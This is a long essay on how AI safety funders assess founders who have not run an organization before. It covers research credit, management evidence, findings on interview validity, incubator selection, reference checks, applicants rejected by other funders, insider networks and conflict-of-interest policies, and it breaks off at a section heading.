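The technical advisors who reviewed MIRI thought that a graduate student with a supervisor would have been substantially more productive than one without. If so, a researcher's best work from a well-run lab may be due largely to the person in charge, and as a founder the researcher would have to provide that supervision for others. Gleave likewise thought that researchers gain a great deal from an organization's structure and mentoring. A commenter in the same LTFF discussion objected that the people who started the existing AI safety research organizations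 had no AI safety mentors themselves. This is a fair point about a young field, but it covers only founders whose organizations survived.

The most relevant research evidence about a future founder may be the work other people did under their guidance. If three students a candidate advised each finished good work on a different question, that is better evidence that the candidate can lead an organization than another paper of their own. The founder's own research ability still matters a lot in the first year, when they may be doing half the research, but it matters less with each hire.

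Co-authorship makes it harder to judge a candidate's research ability from papers. The most admired of the reviewed papers, on self-checking proofs, was by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. Soares explained that MIRI had chosen it mainly for Kumar's contributions on the theorem-proving side, while one reviewer noted that an important idea in it was an earlier proposal of Fallenstein's. Someone who read only the paper couldn't have known how to divide the credit. Open Philanthropy had also steered away from MIRI's older papers, partly because Christiano, by then one of Open Philanthropy's advisors, might have collaborated on them. A grantmaker should ask each co-author separately who had the idea, who did the hard part and who kept the project going. The person who kept it going may be the best suited to found an organization, even if their name comes last.

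AI has weakened papers as evidence in another way. Models can now write code, run experiments and prove theorems, so a strong paper may reflect less of its authors' skill than it would have in 2016. No AI safety funder seems to have published guidance on how to allow for this. Open Philanthropy asked its reviewers how long a graduate student would need to get similar results, and the answer would now be different if the student could use a current model. Work from before these tools is better evidence of unaided skill, but a founder will have the tools, so it may be more useful to learn how the candidate directs a model and decides which of its results to trust. A grantmaker could spend half an hour on one recent paper, asking the candidate to explain the main result without notes, name the step they trust least, and say what they would do if that step were wrong.

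## Judging management ability in someone who has not managed

Coefficient Giving warns Project Tailwind applicants that founders face the ordinary difficulties of a start-up, such as hiring, fundraising and managing people. It wants founders who move quickly, set priorities ruthlessly and can build excellent teams as they grow. It also lists seven kinds of background, any one of which would particularly interest it. Only two of them, experience founding or scaling "companies, non-profits, programs, or events" and an excellent track record of identifying talent, bear directly on management. The others are strong technical ability, experience building complex or security-critical systems, research expertise in machine learning or a related field, experience in auditing or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and exceptional communication.

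A brilliant engineer who has never managed anyone fits this list. That is reasonable for a call meant to attract people, but the grantmaker still has to find out whether the engineer can run a team. The word "events" helps because an untested founder can cite something much smaller than an organization.

### What can stand in for a management record

80,000 Hours looks for signs that a would-be grantmaker judges people well, such as having hired people who were highly successful or introduced collaborators who worked well together. These signs are at least as relevant to judging founders, because the first two or three hires do much of a new organization's early work. A grantmaker can ask candidates to name everyone they have hired, recommended or brought onto a project in recent years, and say how each turned out. The full list matters because anyone who has recommended thirty people will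 have a few successes to mention. Noticing an unknown person who later did excellent work also takes much more judgement than recommending a star student from a famous lab. A candidate who is good at choosing people may still be poor at managing them.

Running a course or conference is some evidence of management ability, because the organizer has to handle a budget, a deadline and an audience, and funders can ask participants how it went. But an event usually ends before the hardest management problems appear. Volunteers who lose interest drift away, so the organizer never has to decide whether to fire them. A program that has run several times is better evidence, especially if somebody else ran it well after the candidate left, because the candidate probably trained a successor or wrote down how things worked.

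Someone who has led a project inside a university or company has done work closer to a founder's, such as dividing up tasks and dealing with colleagues who were late or wrong. However, the employer probably paid the salaries, attracted the applicants and handled any dismissals. The grantmaker should ask which team members the candidate chose, and what the candidate did when one of them stopped delivering. The same questions help with the engineers on Coefficient Giving's list, since building a security-critical system usually takes a team and a CV rarely shows who led it.

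It is a very good sign if former colleagues want to work for the candidate. They have seen the candidate tired and under pressure, and their own careers could suffer if they judge wrongly. But a promise to join "if the grant comes through" is easy to make, and friends may make it out of loyalty. A grantmaker can ask the colleagues directly what salary they would accept, when they would give notice, and what they would find hardest about working for this person.

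Many researchers plan to make up for their inexperience by recruiting an operations partner. This suggests they know what they are bad at, and a good partner can take over the accounts, contracts and much of the hiring process. But the researcher will still decide what people work on and whether the work is good enough, and these are the decisions staff most often resent. The partnership is more useful if the partner can overrule the researcher about something. If the two can't describe a disagreement they have settled, they may not have worked together enough for anyone to judge the partnership.

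Communication is probably the easiest item on the list to overrate. Tailwind's strongest candidates go straight to a short pitch meeting, where a good speaker does well even if they would handle a struggling employee badly.

### What interviews and work tests predict

Psychologists have spent decades comparing candidates' scores on hiring tests with their later job performance. They express the result as a correlation, which is 0 if the score has no predictive value and 1 if it predicts performance perfectly. For many years the standard summary was a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that many of the 1998 figures were too high.

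The error came from how researchers adjusted for selective hiring. If an employer hires only people who score well on a test, the employees' scores are all fairly similar, which makes the correlation between score and performance look weaker than it is. Researchers adjust the correlation upwards to correct for this. They calculated the adjustment from studies that had tested applicants, then applied it to all studies. But about 80 percent of the studies had tested existing employees, whom the employer had chosen by other means, so the correlation had been weakened only a little and the adjustment was much too large.

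The table gives the old and new figures, including updates from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The last column converts the new correlation into the chance that someone who scores in the top half will perform better than average, assuming that scores and performance both follow bell curves. Someone chosen without a test would have a 50 percent chance.

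| Method | 1998 correlation | Revised correlation | Chance that a top-half scorer performs above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample (doing part of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Assessment center (simulated tasks, mostly for managers) | 0.37 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
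| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

These are averages, and the results vary a lot between studies. For structured interviews, Sackett and colleagues put the middle 80 percent of settings between 0.18 and 0.66. At the bottom of that range, a structured interview is no better than an average unstructured one.

Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the revised ranking misleading because it compares adjusted figures for some methods with unadjusted figures for others. A separate analysis by Wingate, Bourdage and Steel (2025), *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs*, is less favorable to interviews. According to Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us* (2024), it covered more than 30,000 people and found that interviews explain 9 percent of the variation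 in job performance. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.3, or about a 60 percent chance on the scale above. So small differences between the methods at the top of the table shouldn't count for much. The case for structuring an interview is stronger, because both the 1998 and the revised figures put structured interviews well ahead of unstructured ones.

The low figure for experience means only that a few more years in a job make little difference on average. It doesn't imply that someone who has never managed will do as well as someone who has.

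Applying the other figures to founders is also risky. They come from employees in existing jobs, most of whom had a boss, whereas founders partly have to work out what their job is. Sackett and colleagues point out that work samples and knowledge tests don't generally suit people who will learn the job after starting it, and that it is unclear whether structured interviews work as well for inexperienced candidates. Grantmakers also face the narrowing of scores that complicated the research. By the time a funder interviews its last five candidates, it has rejected the obviously weak ones, so differences between the remaining scores predict less than the table suggests. A funder can reasonably use an interview score to adjust an existing estimate slightly, but it would be unwise to let a narrow difference in scores decide who gets the money.

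### Testing a founder

A grantmaker can prepare a structured interview in under an hour by choosing five or six questions and writing down what weak and strong answers would contain. The grantmaker then scores each answer before forming an overall view. Sackett and colleagues found that methods that sample the behavior a job requires, including questions that begin "tell me about a time when", tend to predict job performance better than tests of general traits.

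The grantmaker should ask the candidate to describe a serious disagreement with someone they worked with, including when they first noticed it, what they said and what happened next. A strong answer includes a date, an awkward conversation and something the candidate got wrong. It is a bad sign if the candidate blames everyone else, or can't think of a conflict, which may mean they avoid conflict. The grantmaker should also ask about dismissing someone. An untested founder has probably never fired anyone, but may have taken a co-author off a paper or told a volunteer to stop. If not, the grantmaker can ask what the candidate would do about a likeable first hire whose work is still poor after four months. A real event is better evidence than a hypothetical answer, because almost anyone can describe a sensible policy, and the grantmaker can check a real event with the other people involved.

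A hiring plan and first-year budget are useful mainly as a basis for discussion, because an AI model or an experienced friend can write good ones for the candidate. Suppose a candidate asks for $600,000 to run a team of four for a year, at an average salary of $120,000. Salaries come to $480,000, and payroll taxes and benefits at 20 percent add $96,000, which leaves $24,000 for computing, rent, travel and accounting. The budget also assumes that all four people start on the first day. If two start in month five, the organization spends $96,000 less on staff and loses four months of work from each of them. The grantmaker can ask who the first hire would be, what happens if that person says no, and what the candidate would cut if only half the money came.

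A paid work test can come closer to the job. The grantmaker could give the candidate a junior researcher's muddled draft, a note that the project is six weeks late, and three hours to write feedback to the researcher and a new plan. The test is most informative if the two then discuss the feedback, with the grantmaker playing a researcher who thinks it is unfair. If the test is unpaid, candidates with savings can afford to try harder than those without.

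Watching someone work with others is the slowest way to judge their management ability, and a grantmaker with a queue of proposals can seldom do it. Incubators, programs that help people start organizations, do it routinely.

### How incubators choose founders

Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit that incubates AI safety organizations, first proposed a three-month program for up to 20 people. Under the original criteria in *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program*, everyone had to be "easy to work with", researchers needed some aptitude for research management, and generalists needed about two years of project management experience. Catalyze planned to have a panel of outside experts judge the research proposals so its staff could concentrate on assessing the applicants.

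Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Incubation Program Applications Open* describes the two phases of the pilot, which ran over the winter of 2024–25. In the first, participants did short online projects with different possible co-founders while developing their proposals. Each then decided whether to commit to a partner, and Catalyze assessed whether the pair should go on to the second phase, a month of building the organization together in London. People who had tried working with a candidate therefore judged them before Catalyze did. It is difficult for a candidate to fool people this way, although someone who is pleasant to work with as an equal for a few weeks can still be an unpleasant boss.

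BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, does a five-day version of this. Its *Incubator Week* invites people to bring a friend, colleague or early co-founder and work on a real problem together, and only occasionally accepts someone alone. Those who decide to go ahead can pitch for up to $200,000, which BlueDot can provide within two weeks. According to *Announcing Incubator Week v2*, BlueDot planned to fill the second edition with the strongest and most entrepreneurial people from one of its courses, so its staff may have seen an applicant's thinking for weeks beforehand.

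The longest-running program of this kind, Charity Entrepreneurship (also called Ambitious Impact since 2024), is outside AI safety. It trains people for two months to start charities, mostly in global health and animal welfare. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Apply* lists five selection stages: a half-hour form, a three-hour test, a half-hour recorded interview, another three-hour test and an hour-long live interview. Participants then do small projects together, partly to find a co-founder.

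According to Charity Entrepreneurship's figures for its 2019 selection, scores from the two interviews had a correlation of 0.62 with each other but only about 0.2 with the test tasks. The interviews and tasks probably measured different abilities, which is a good reason to use both. Interview scores had a higher correlation with being accepted than test scores did (about 0.59 against 0.47), but this isn't evidence that interviews predict performance better, because the staff used those scores to decide whom to accept. The whole process took staff about 213 hours, or 12.5 hours for each person accepted, which is reasonable before a grant of several hundred thousand dollars.

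One comparable program is Founding to Give, which Ambitious Impact used to run for founders of for-profit companies. *AIM's Founding to Give Program* (Baas and T.K., 2026) reviews it. Theory of Change Makers, a year-long program in Latin America that Open Philanthropy funded, chose its first cohort with interviews and trial tasks.

| Program | Applicants | Admitted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
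| Charity Entrepreneurship, 2019 | 145 | 17 (12%), of whom 13 took part | About five new charities |
| Founding to Give, two cohorts | Over 3,000 | 38 (about 1%) | 24 start-ups |
| Catalyze Impact, pilot | Over 200 | Up to 20 in the original plan | 11 organizations |
| Theory of Change Makers, first cohort | Nearly 200 | 20 (about 10%) | Year-long program |

Reaching a late stage in a program with a low admission rate is useful evidence about a candidate. The low rate doesn't necessarily mean the program selects carefully, since it also depends on how many unsuitable people apply. Alexandra Bos, who started Catalyze, listed among her credentials that she had reached roughly the top 3 percent of more than 1,000 applicants to Charity Entrepreneurship. A grantmaker can ask any candidate how far they got in such processes.

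Theory of Change Makers also looked at why people wanted to found an organization. Its founder noticed that a few applicants liked the idea of being a founder, and warns funders to watch for ego, resentment and a need for power. In the interview, applicants had to persuade a donor to support their future organization instead of the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets very cheaply. The applicants with the best answers acknowledged how good the alternative was. A grantmaker could ask an AI safety founder to argue for funding their project instead of an established group doing similar work.

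So far, these programs have published much more about starting organizations than about how well their founders run them. Catalyze Impact hoped in its proposal that at least 30 percent of its organizations would each raise over $1 million within a year. Its update some months after the pilot highlighted three of them. Luthien, which turns research on controlling untrusted AI models into usable software, had raised nearly $190,000, Coordinal Research $110,000 and Wiser Human $15,000. BlueDot backed one start-up from its first group of seven, Exona, which works on pricing the risk of AI models and has since raised more money. BlueDot also reports that past cohorts, 50 people in total, have raised over $10 million from other funders. Ambitious Impact's *Impact Review* reports that Charity Entrepreneurship has launched more than 50 charities in over five years. About 85 percent of participants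 secure $100,000–200,000 at the start, according to a listing for the *Charity Entrepreneurship Incubation Program*.

Money raised measures what funders think, and a funder may be relying on the incubator's choice. More useful measures would be how many founding pairs are still together after two years and how many of their early employees have left, but no incubator seems to have compared such outcomes with its selection scores. Some of the people incubators choose would have founded something anyway. The median Founding to Give participant put the chance of doing so within three years at 65–75 percent. This is good news for a grantmaker because it suggests that the selection finds people who really want to do the job.

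### Two hard cases

*How I got accepted into AIM's Charity Entrepreneurship* is a first-hand account by a founder who applied in early 2023 as a third-year college student, after the deadline and with no experience in global health. The student had little experience resembling management beyond co-founding a university effective altruism group. But the student had listed the skills a founder needs, including delegation and estimating how long work takes, and invented exercises to practice the weak ones. Charity Entrepreneurship accepted the student, who later launched Access to Medicines Initiative, which works to keep contraceptives in stock in Nigerian public health facilities.

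A grantmaker who went by the CV would have said no. But the student had started something and had looked for their own weaknesses without being asked, which was some evidence in their favor. The two months of training also gave the staff and possible co-founders time to find out more before anyone committed much money. A funder should try to watch someone like this work before deciding, and if it can't do so itself, it can send them to a program that will. This case doesn't show that funders should back third-year students in general, because the people who write such accounts are the ones who got in and succeeded. The founder believes that the process rejects good people more often than it accepts bad ones, which is plausible but hard for a successful applicant to know.

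The other case, from 80,000 Hours, is a composite of several real ones. An applicant's last project fell apart because they screamed at their subordinates. They have since had anger management training and seem to get along with their current team. 80,000 Hours asks whether a grantmaker should still count this against the proposal, and how to monitor the situation after making a grant.

An applicant's past screaming should count against them. Founders have more power over their employees than most managers, because a new organization has no personnel department and often no independent board, and the employees' salaries depend on the founder's next grant. The applicant's good relations with the current team are evidence in their favor, but weaker than they look. People who dislike the applicant have probably left, those who remain may hope for jobs, and the team may not yet have been through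 a bad month like the ones that set off the screaming.

How much such a history should count depends partly on the alternative. Suppose a typical new organization has a 10 percent chance of collapsing because of how the founder treats staff, and this one has a 25 percent chance. If a collapse destroys all the value, the project is worth about a sixth less than it would be with a typical founder. A much better project could easily make up for that. But this calculation leaves out the employees, who would bear most of the harm and get none of the benefit of the funder's bet. An untested founder with no such history is also a risk, since nobody has seen how they behave when their employees fail.

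An applicant who can say what they did, to whom, and what they now do when they feel themselves about to do it again is safer to fund than one who describes a "difficult team". The grantmaker can then reduce the risk by changing the job. 80,000 Hours mentions funding only part of the work or funding the team for a different project. Here, the funder could support the applicant's own research with no staff, or require a co-founder who manages everyone else. If there are employees, they need someone outside the organization to call, such as a board member the founder didn't choose, and the grantmaker should talk to the employees privately after three months and again after six.

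All this takes time, and 80,000 Hours counts the need for close supervision as a drawback because it leaves less time for other grants. The grantmaker should probably decline an applicant who objects to these conditions. If the applicant accepts them, the decision should depend heavily on what the people who left the last project say.

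## Taking references and learning what other funders know

80,000 Hours points out that applicants may skew what they say to improve their chances, so grantmakers also talk to neutral experts and to people who have worked closely with the applicant. The most useful references often come from people the applicant wouldn't think to suggest, such as those who left the applicant's last project.

### Whom to ask and what to ask

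A grantmaker can ask the candidate for four or five names, including a former manager, a close collaborator and someone the candidate supervised. The manager will know whether the candidate finished things, while someone they supervised can describe how they took bad news. Many untested founders have never had an employee, but a student they mentored or a volunteer at an event they ran can describe this too. It is also worth calling any funder that has already given the candidate money.

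The grantmaker should then find one or two people the candidate did not name. They can look at author lists and old staff pages, and end each call by asking who else worked with the candidate and who would disagree with what the referee said. Before contacting anyone, the grantmaker should ask the candidate whom the funder must not contact. Someone who hasn't told their employer about the plan could lose their job over a careless email.

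Referees tend to answer general questions with general praise, so it is better to ask them for comparisons and specific events. A referee who calls the candidate excellent may hesitate when asked how the candidate compares with the best three people they have worked with. The grantmaker can also ask what the candidate did the last time a project went wrong, and whether the referee would take a job working for them. Every referee should get the same main questions, as in a structured interview. How long and how recently the referee worked with the candidate also matters, as does whether the referee would gain anything from the grant.

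Research on ordinary hiring suggests that references help a little. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review gave reference checks a correlation of 0.26 with job performance. If that is right, someone with above-average references has about a 58 percent chance of performing better than average, compared with 50 percent for someone chosen without them. The true correlation may be lower, since several of the review's figures turned out to be too high. Taylor, Pajo and colleagues found in 2004 that structured telephone references modestly predicted supervisors' later ratings. Baxter and colleagues found in 1981 that two recommendation letters by one writer about different applicants were more alike than two letters by different writers about the same applicant. A grantmaker who has heard a referee describe several people is therefore better able to interpret that referee's next description.

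None of these studies tested founders. Funders most want references to reveal the rare fact that should stop a grant, such as faked data, and a correlation is a poor measure of that because most calls don't change the decision.

A friend's praise is weak evidence that a candidate is good. Suppose that 30 percent of candidates are good, and that a friend would praise 95 percent of the good ones and 80 percent of the weak ones. The friend's praise raises the chance that a candidate is good to only about 34 percent. A former manager with nothing to gain might strongly recommend 60 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the weak ones, and that recommendation raises the chance to about 56 percent. A friend's lukewarm reference is much more informative than their praise, because it lowers the chance to about 10 percent.

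In 2019, Oliver Habryka, who managed grants at LTFF and later started Lightcone Commons, evaluated an applicant referred by the economist Tyler Cowen, who runs his own grant program. Habryka counted the referral in the applicant's favor, but gave it less weight because he didn't know how easily Cowen gave referrals.

### Bad news given in confidence

Referees often share their most damaging information only in confidence. At the start of the call, the grantmaker and the referee should agree on whether the grantmaker may tell colleagues, raise the matter with the candidate, or do neither. A grantmaker who promises complete secrecy may hear an accusation that they have no way to check but can't put out of their mind.

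The grantmaker should next establish whether the referee saw the event or heard about it. Three people who tell the same story may all have heard it from a fourth, so the grantmaker should ask each of them where it came from. If the matter is serious, the candidate should get a chance to respond, and the grantmaker can often arrange this without identifying the source. For example, asking why three people left a project in the same spring doesn't reveal which of them complained.

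In 2023, an LTFF manager published anonymized examples of rejected applications. In one, a colleague passed on rumors about the applicant, and the manager investigated separately before deciding that the applicant's conduct ruled out a grant. The manager listed credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data, harm to others at work and broken contracts as the kinds of findings that lead to this decision. In another example, the manager started looking into minor worries about an applicant's history, then learned that another funder had already given the applicant a grant, apparently without the same checks. The manager followed up later and was reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true. Funders who hear a rumor have good reason to spend two more hours on the applicant, but the rumor alone is a poor reason for rejection.

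Busy evaluators don't always have two hours to check references. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who was one of six evaluators in a 2021 SFF round, found that a vague sentence of concern about an applicant's competence could do the applicant a lot of damage. Untested founders are especially vulnerable, because fewer people know them well enough to contradict the concern. A sensible rule is that anyone who raises a concern in a funding discussion must say how they know, even if they can't name their source.

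### How acquaintance entered LTFF's decisions

Funders seldom publish the real reasons for their grants. LTFF was unusually open about its early 2019 round, in which it recommended 23 grants totaling $923,150 from nearly 100 applications. The manager most in favor of each grant explained why, sometimes at length, and Habryka then answered readers' questions.

Personal acquaintance influenced these decisions. One manager recommended an independent researcher who had led six engineers for two years at a software company the two had founded together. The manager thought the research directions promising, reported learning a lot about AI safety whenever they talked, and noted that researchers at MIRI would assess the work. Watching someone lead a team for two years provides better evidence than any reference call. But the manager was also judging a former business partner, and a stranger with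 equally good ideas would not have had those conversations with the manager.

Habryka sometimes relied on other people's opinions, even when he had doubts himself. He recommended a grant to a doctoral student who worked on measuring how much an AI system changes its surroundings, although he doubted that this research would lead to much. He admired how the student had approached it, and other researchers he trusted were excited by the work. Without their endorsement, he wrote, he probably wouldn't have recommended the grant, or at least not such a large one. He also recommended a forecasting project without assessing it in detail, because two other funders had already investigated it.

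Funders could also support people they didn't know. Habryka recommended $28,000 to give math olympiad contestants copies of a Harry Potter fan novel about scientific thinking, although he didn't know the organizer and had no strong endorsement of him. He called this the weakest part of the case, but went ahead because the organizer was working with two groups that had done similar projects well, and because little could go wrong.

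Readers objected that living near a grantmaker, or knowing one, shouldn't help anyone get a grant. Habryka replied that he had never dealt directly with about 6 of the 14 grantees he had written about. But he said that someone at the fund had at least a second-hand connection to most applicants, and that he had turned down some good plans because he had no time to assess the people behind them. He estimated that checking a complete stranger took at least five extra hours, and often ten, for interviews, testimonials and so on. For 50 plausible strangers, that would be 250 to 500 hours, split between five managers who all had other jobs.

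One reader suggested that managers who lacked the time should judge proposals blind. Habryka expected that the average grant made on the application alone would do more harm than good. He offered no data for this, and it seems too pessimistic for small grants to people who want to study for a few months. It is more plausible for founding grants, where much of the risk depends on who the founder is. Blind reading could still help funders decide, at an earlier stage, which strangers get the ten hours.

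Habryka also gave credit for good judgement shown in public discussions, such as on online forums. This helps candidates with no contacts, because a few careful public write-ups can give a grantmaker some of the evidence that people get from working with someone.

### Applicants whom other funders refused

A project that looks good but remains unfunded may have been unlucky, or better-informed funders may have turned it down for good reasons (adverse selection).

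Suppose 30 percent of applicants are good, and a funder rejects 40 percent of the good ones and 85 percent of the weak ones. The table shows what happens when 1,000 applicants go through two such funders.

| Group | Good | Weak | Chance that an applicant is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Rejected by the first funder | 120 | 595 | 17% |
| Rejected by both, each judging independently | 48 | 506 | 9% |
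| Rejected by both, the second copying the first | 120 | 595 | 17% |

A third funder who doesn't know about the rejections would start with a 30 percent chance that the applicant is good, which is far too high. But a funder who treats every rejection as independent evidence can be too pessimistic, since a second rejection adds no information if the second funder only copied the first. Copying is also much worse for good applicants. Two independent funders both reject 48 of the 300 good applicants, or 16 percent, while a funder and its copier both reject 40 percent.

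The reason for a rejection matters more than the number of rejections. If the first funder said no because it doesn't pay people in the applicant's country, the chance that the applicant is good stays at about 30 percent.

The LTFF's examples from 2023 illustrate such reasons. In one, an academic proposed research on existential safety in an area that none of the managers knew. The manager found a respected scientist in a neighboring field, who said the idea was a common line of inquiry there, although the application had described it as new. In another, the applicant had some endorsements from people in the field, but after careful reading the managers couldn't see how the work differed from research that simply makes AI more capable. A third applicant sounded smart and had a promising plan, but had produced nothing from an earlier LTFF grant and never explained why. The most common reason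 among the examples was probably mediocre earlier results. Outside funders would have struggled to see most of this from the application alone, and some later funded similar projects.

The manager had also heard of donors who funded projects because they felt sure LTFF would do so anyway and they could move faster. These donors hadn't checked with LTFF, which had already rejected some of the projects.

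Funders have good reasons not to publish their rejections. Some information is confidential, writing it up takes time, and it would be cruel to publicize the failings of people who only asked for money. Other funders might also copy a published rejection, and the prospect of one could put off good applicants. Funders can still discuss rejections in a private call, but the manager said other funders often didn't think to ask whether LTFF had turned a project down. A grantmaker can ask every applicant which funders have rejected them, what reasons those funders gave, and whether the grantmaker may speak to those funders. Candidates do best to list their rejections with the reasons, because the funder may well hear about them anyway.

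Shared application pools make such questions easier to answer, but they don't guarantee an independent evaluation. According to *Closing the LTFF*, some of the fund's managers planned to help judge the Lightcone Commons round that took in the fund's applications, so they may have reassessed applicants they had previously misjudged.

Not everyone thinks adverse selection deserves much effort. Someone from Manifund replied to the 2023 examples with the venture capital argument that missing one great success is worse than backing 99 failures. If one project in 100 does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing, funding them all does a net 600 units of good. But if two do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding them all does a net 1,000 units of harm. The argument depends on how harmful the worst projects are. Another reader gave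 examples of how an AI safety project can do damage, including combative public outreach and careless handling of dangerous information.

The Manifund commenter's own company, a prediction market, looked "pretty sketchy" when it first applied for money. A well-known start-up program rejected it, and a small grant program later funded it. This is only one success, and its founder chose the example, but it is consistent with the calculation above, in which about one in eleven applicants rejected independently by two funders is still good. Funding an applicant whom others have rejected makes sense if the grant is small, a failure would hurt nobody, and the grantmaker can explain why the earlier funders were mistaken.

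### The case for and against trusted networks

A grantmaker who knows many people in the field may learn in ten minutes, by messaging a trusted colleague, what would take a stranger ten hours to find out about an applicant. People are also more candid with someone they trust, especially about misconduct, which hardly ever appears in a written reference. Grantmakers' contacts can also lead them to people whom bigger funders overlook. One reader of LTFF's 2019 grant explanations assumed that 20 of the 23 grants went to projects that neither individual donors nor larger funders would have found, but nobody had checked this.

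Mowshowitz, an evaluator in the 2021 SFF round, thought the other evaluators were conscientious but had too little time. By his account, they relied on impressions they already had of the applicants, and some organizations received six- or seven-figure grants after very little investigation. The evaluators directed $9.6 million, most of it to organizations that openly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. SFF has no formal tie to the movement, and Mowshowitz rejects many of its ideas.

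He drew up ten pieces of advice for applicants, stressing that he was describing what worked and not what he would like people to do:

- Apply, even if the application is a quick one.
- Ask for a lot of money, because under the SFF method a larger request tended to bring a larger grant.
- Have a credible case for being able to use that much.
- Tell an easily understood story about impact that fits a cause the evaluators already accept.
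- Show basic competence and an ability to carry out plans.
- Show that the organization will stick to the aims the evaluators care about.
- Get to know insiders, but not so closely that they have to withdraw from the decision.
- Avoid obvious risks of doing harm.
- Avoid associations that make people uncomfortable.
- Don't get caught lying.

By his account, people who knew insiders had three advantages. They heard about the fund and knew what it wanted, evaluators could ask friends about them, and people trusted them to behave in familiar ways. Only the second has much to do with a project's quality. His last piece of advice came from a recent case in which an organization lost a substantial amount because its claims of impact rested on a faulty calculation, which it didn't correct after someone pointed out the error.

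Evaluators in 2021 had more money than good places to spend it, so his advice may work less well when funding is scarce. The safest parts for an untested founder are applying, explaining the plan in terms an evaluator already understands, and correcting mistakes at once. Asking for as much as possible is riskier, because a grantmaker who reads the budget line by line will soon notice padding.

Relying on networks also makes funders more likely to make the same mistakes. If five evaluators all rely on the same friend's opinion, they have only one independent opinion, as in the last row of the table above. In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued that the whole field has this problem. He reviewed the professional profiles of the AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, LTFF and SFF. He found nobody who had made grants at a traditional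 foundation, and only about half a dozen people with any experience of philanthropy outside effective altruism, mostly in fundraising or front-line work. He added that these grantmakers couldn't have learned grantmaking by trial and error either, because the results of AI policy grants are so hard to measure.

He proposed that funders use written scoring criteria, each worth a fixed number of points, and explain any decision that departs from the scores. He had used such a system for five years in grant competitions for homelessness services, where a program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. He was also unhappy that he had built his group without ever learning what results its funders expected. A new research group has nothing as easy to count as apartments, so points would work less well for founding grants. But a rubric for the reference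 calls is easy to write, and it would show whether a grantmaker is holding a stranger to a higher standard than a friend.

Habryka defended LTFF's reliance on insiders in 2019, saying that very few people have a record of good judgement in this field and nearly all of them hold other full-time jobs. He added that the fund had deliberately picked managers whose networks didn't overlap, and that he trusted people because he had worked on problems with them, not because he met them at parties. These are good arguments for asking insiders what they know but weaker ones for letting them decide, and part-time evaluators like LTFF's are more likely than professional grantmakers to have worked with the applicants.

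The people running LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, have somewhat broader experience. The head of EA Funds spent 16 years in nongovernmental organizations, including work on grantmaking, and the fund's own head worked in venture capital before running an AI grant program. The fund has promised quarterly reports explaining representative grants, starting before the end of 2026. These would let outsiders see how far its grantmaking reaches beyond its own network.

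### Conflicts of interest

In a small field, the person who knows the most about a candidate is often a friend, former colleague or partner. The best-documented case is OpenAI, a much larger organization than most founding grants support. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit founded in 2015. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement and help oversee its safety and governance work.

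The funder disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Both men had advised it on MIRI the year before. The funder had relied largely on its technical advisors when it concluded that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organizations most worth getting close to.

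Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant rested mainly on the partnership, and that existing informal relationships would make it easier for the two organizations to talk. It had also consulted other AI labs and safety groups. Easier communication is a coherent reason for wanting ties to a grantee, but it doesn't address the worry that the ties affected the judgement. Open Philanthropy named the relationships publicly but didn't explain how it had limited their influence, so readers couldn't tell whether someone without those ties would have made the same decision.

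Five months later, the funder stopped publishing such disclosures by default and removed most of the old ones from its website. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives privacy as one reason, since some disclosures seemed to intrude needlessly on staff and grantees. Decision-makers still considered the relationships before approving any grant. It is reasonable not to publish who lives with whom, but without the disclosures outsiders have to trust the funder's internal checks.

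Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* currently requires everyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors, financial supporters and other interests that might overlap with their work, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team decides how to handle each conflict. The investigator may have to tell the people who approve the grant, accept an independent reviewer, or withdraw, depending on how strong the conflict is and whether anyone else can do the review. Staff never get into trouble for disclosing too much, but failing to disclose can count as poor performance.

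The policy also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, and suggests they act as observers or give detailed feedback instead. An earlier Open Philanthropy summary had no section on boards. An arrangement like Karnofsky's seat at OpenAI would now need an exception.

LTFF handled conflicts of interest differently. In the 2019 round, Habryka recommended a grant to a nonprofit that was technically his employer, because it provided operational support to the web forum he ran. He disclosed this publicly and wrote the explanation for the grant himself. Under a later draft policy, fund managers would by default withdraw from evaluating romantic partners, close friends, housemates and close colleagues. They would not vote or read the evaluation, so that the other managers could speak freely, but they could still comment on the applicant as an outside referee would. If nobody else understood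 the subject and no other good funder could take the application, the fund preferred a conflicted evaluation to none, after its leaders had discussed the case.

Strict withdrawal can reduce an organization's funding. Mowshowitz had to withdraw from judging one organization in the 2021 round, and believes he would otherwise have directed a decent amount of money to it. LTFF's compromise suits funders with few staff, because the friend's knowledge still reaches the people deciding. A founder who is close to somebody at a fund should say so in the application and offer that person as a reference.

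## Deciding whether to back the person or the agenda

After the reference calls, a grantmaker often likes the founder much more than the plan, or the reverse. Everyone who has worked with the founder may admire them while the plan looks thin, or the plan may fill an obvious gap but come from someone who seems only adequate. Start-up investors call this choosing between the jockey (the founder) and the horse (the plan).

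### The case for backing the person

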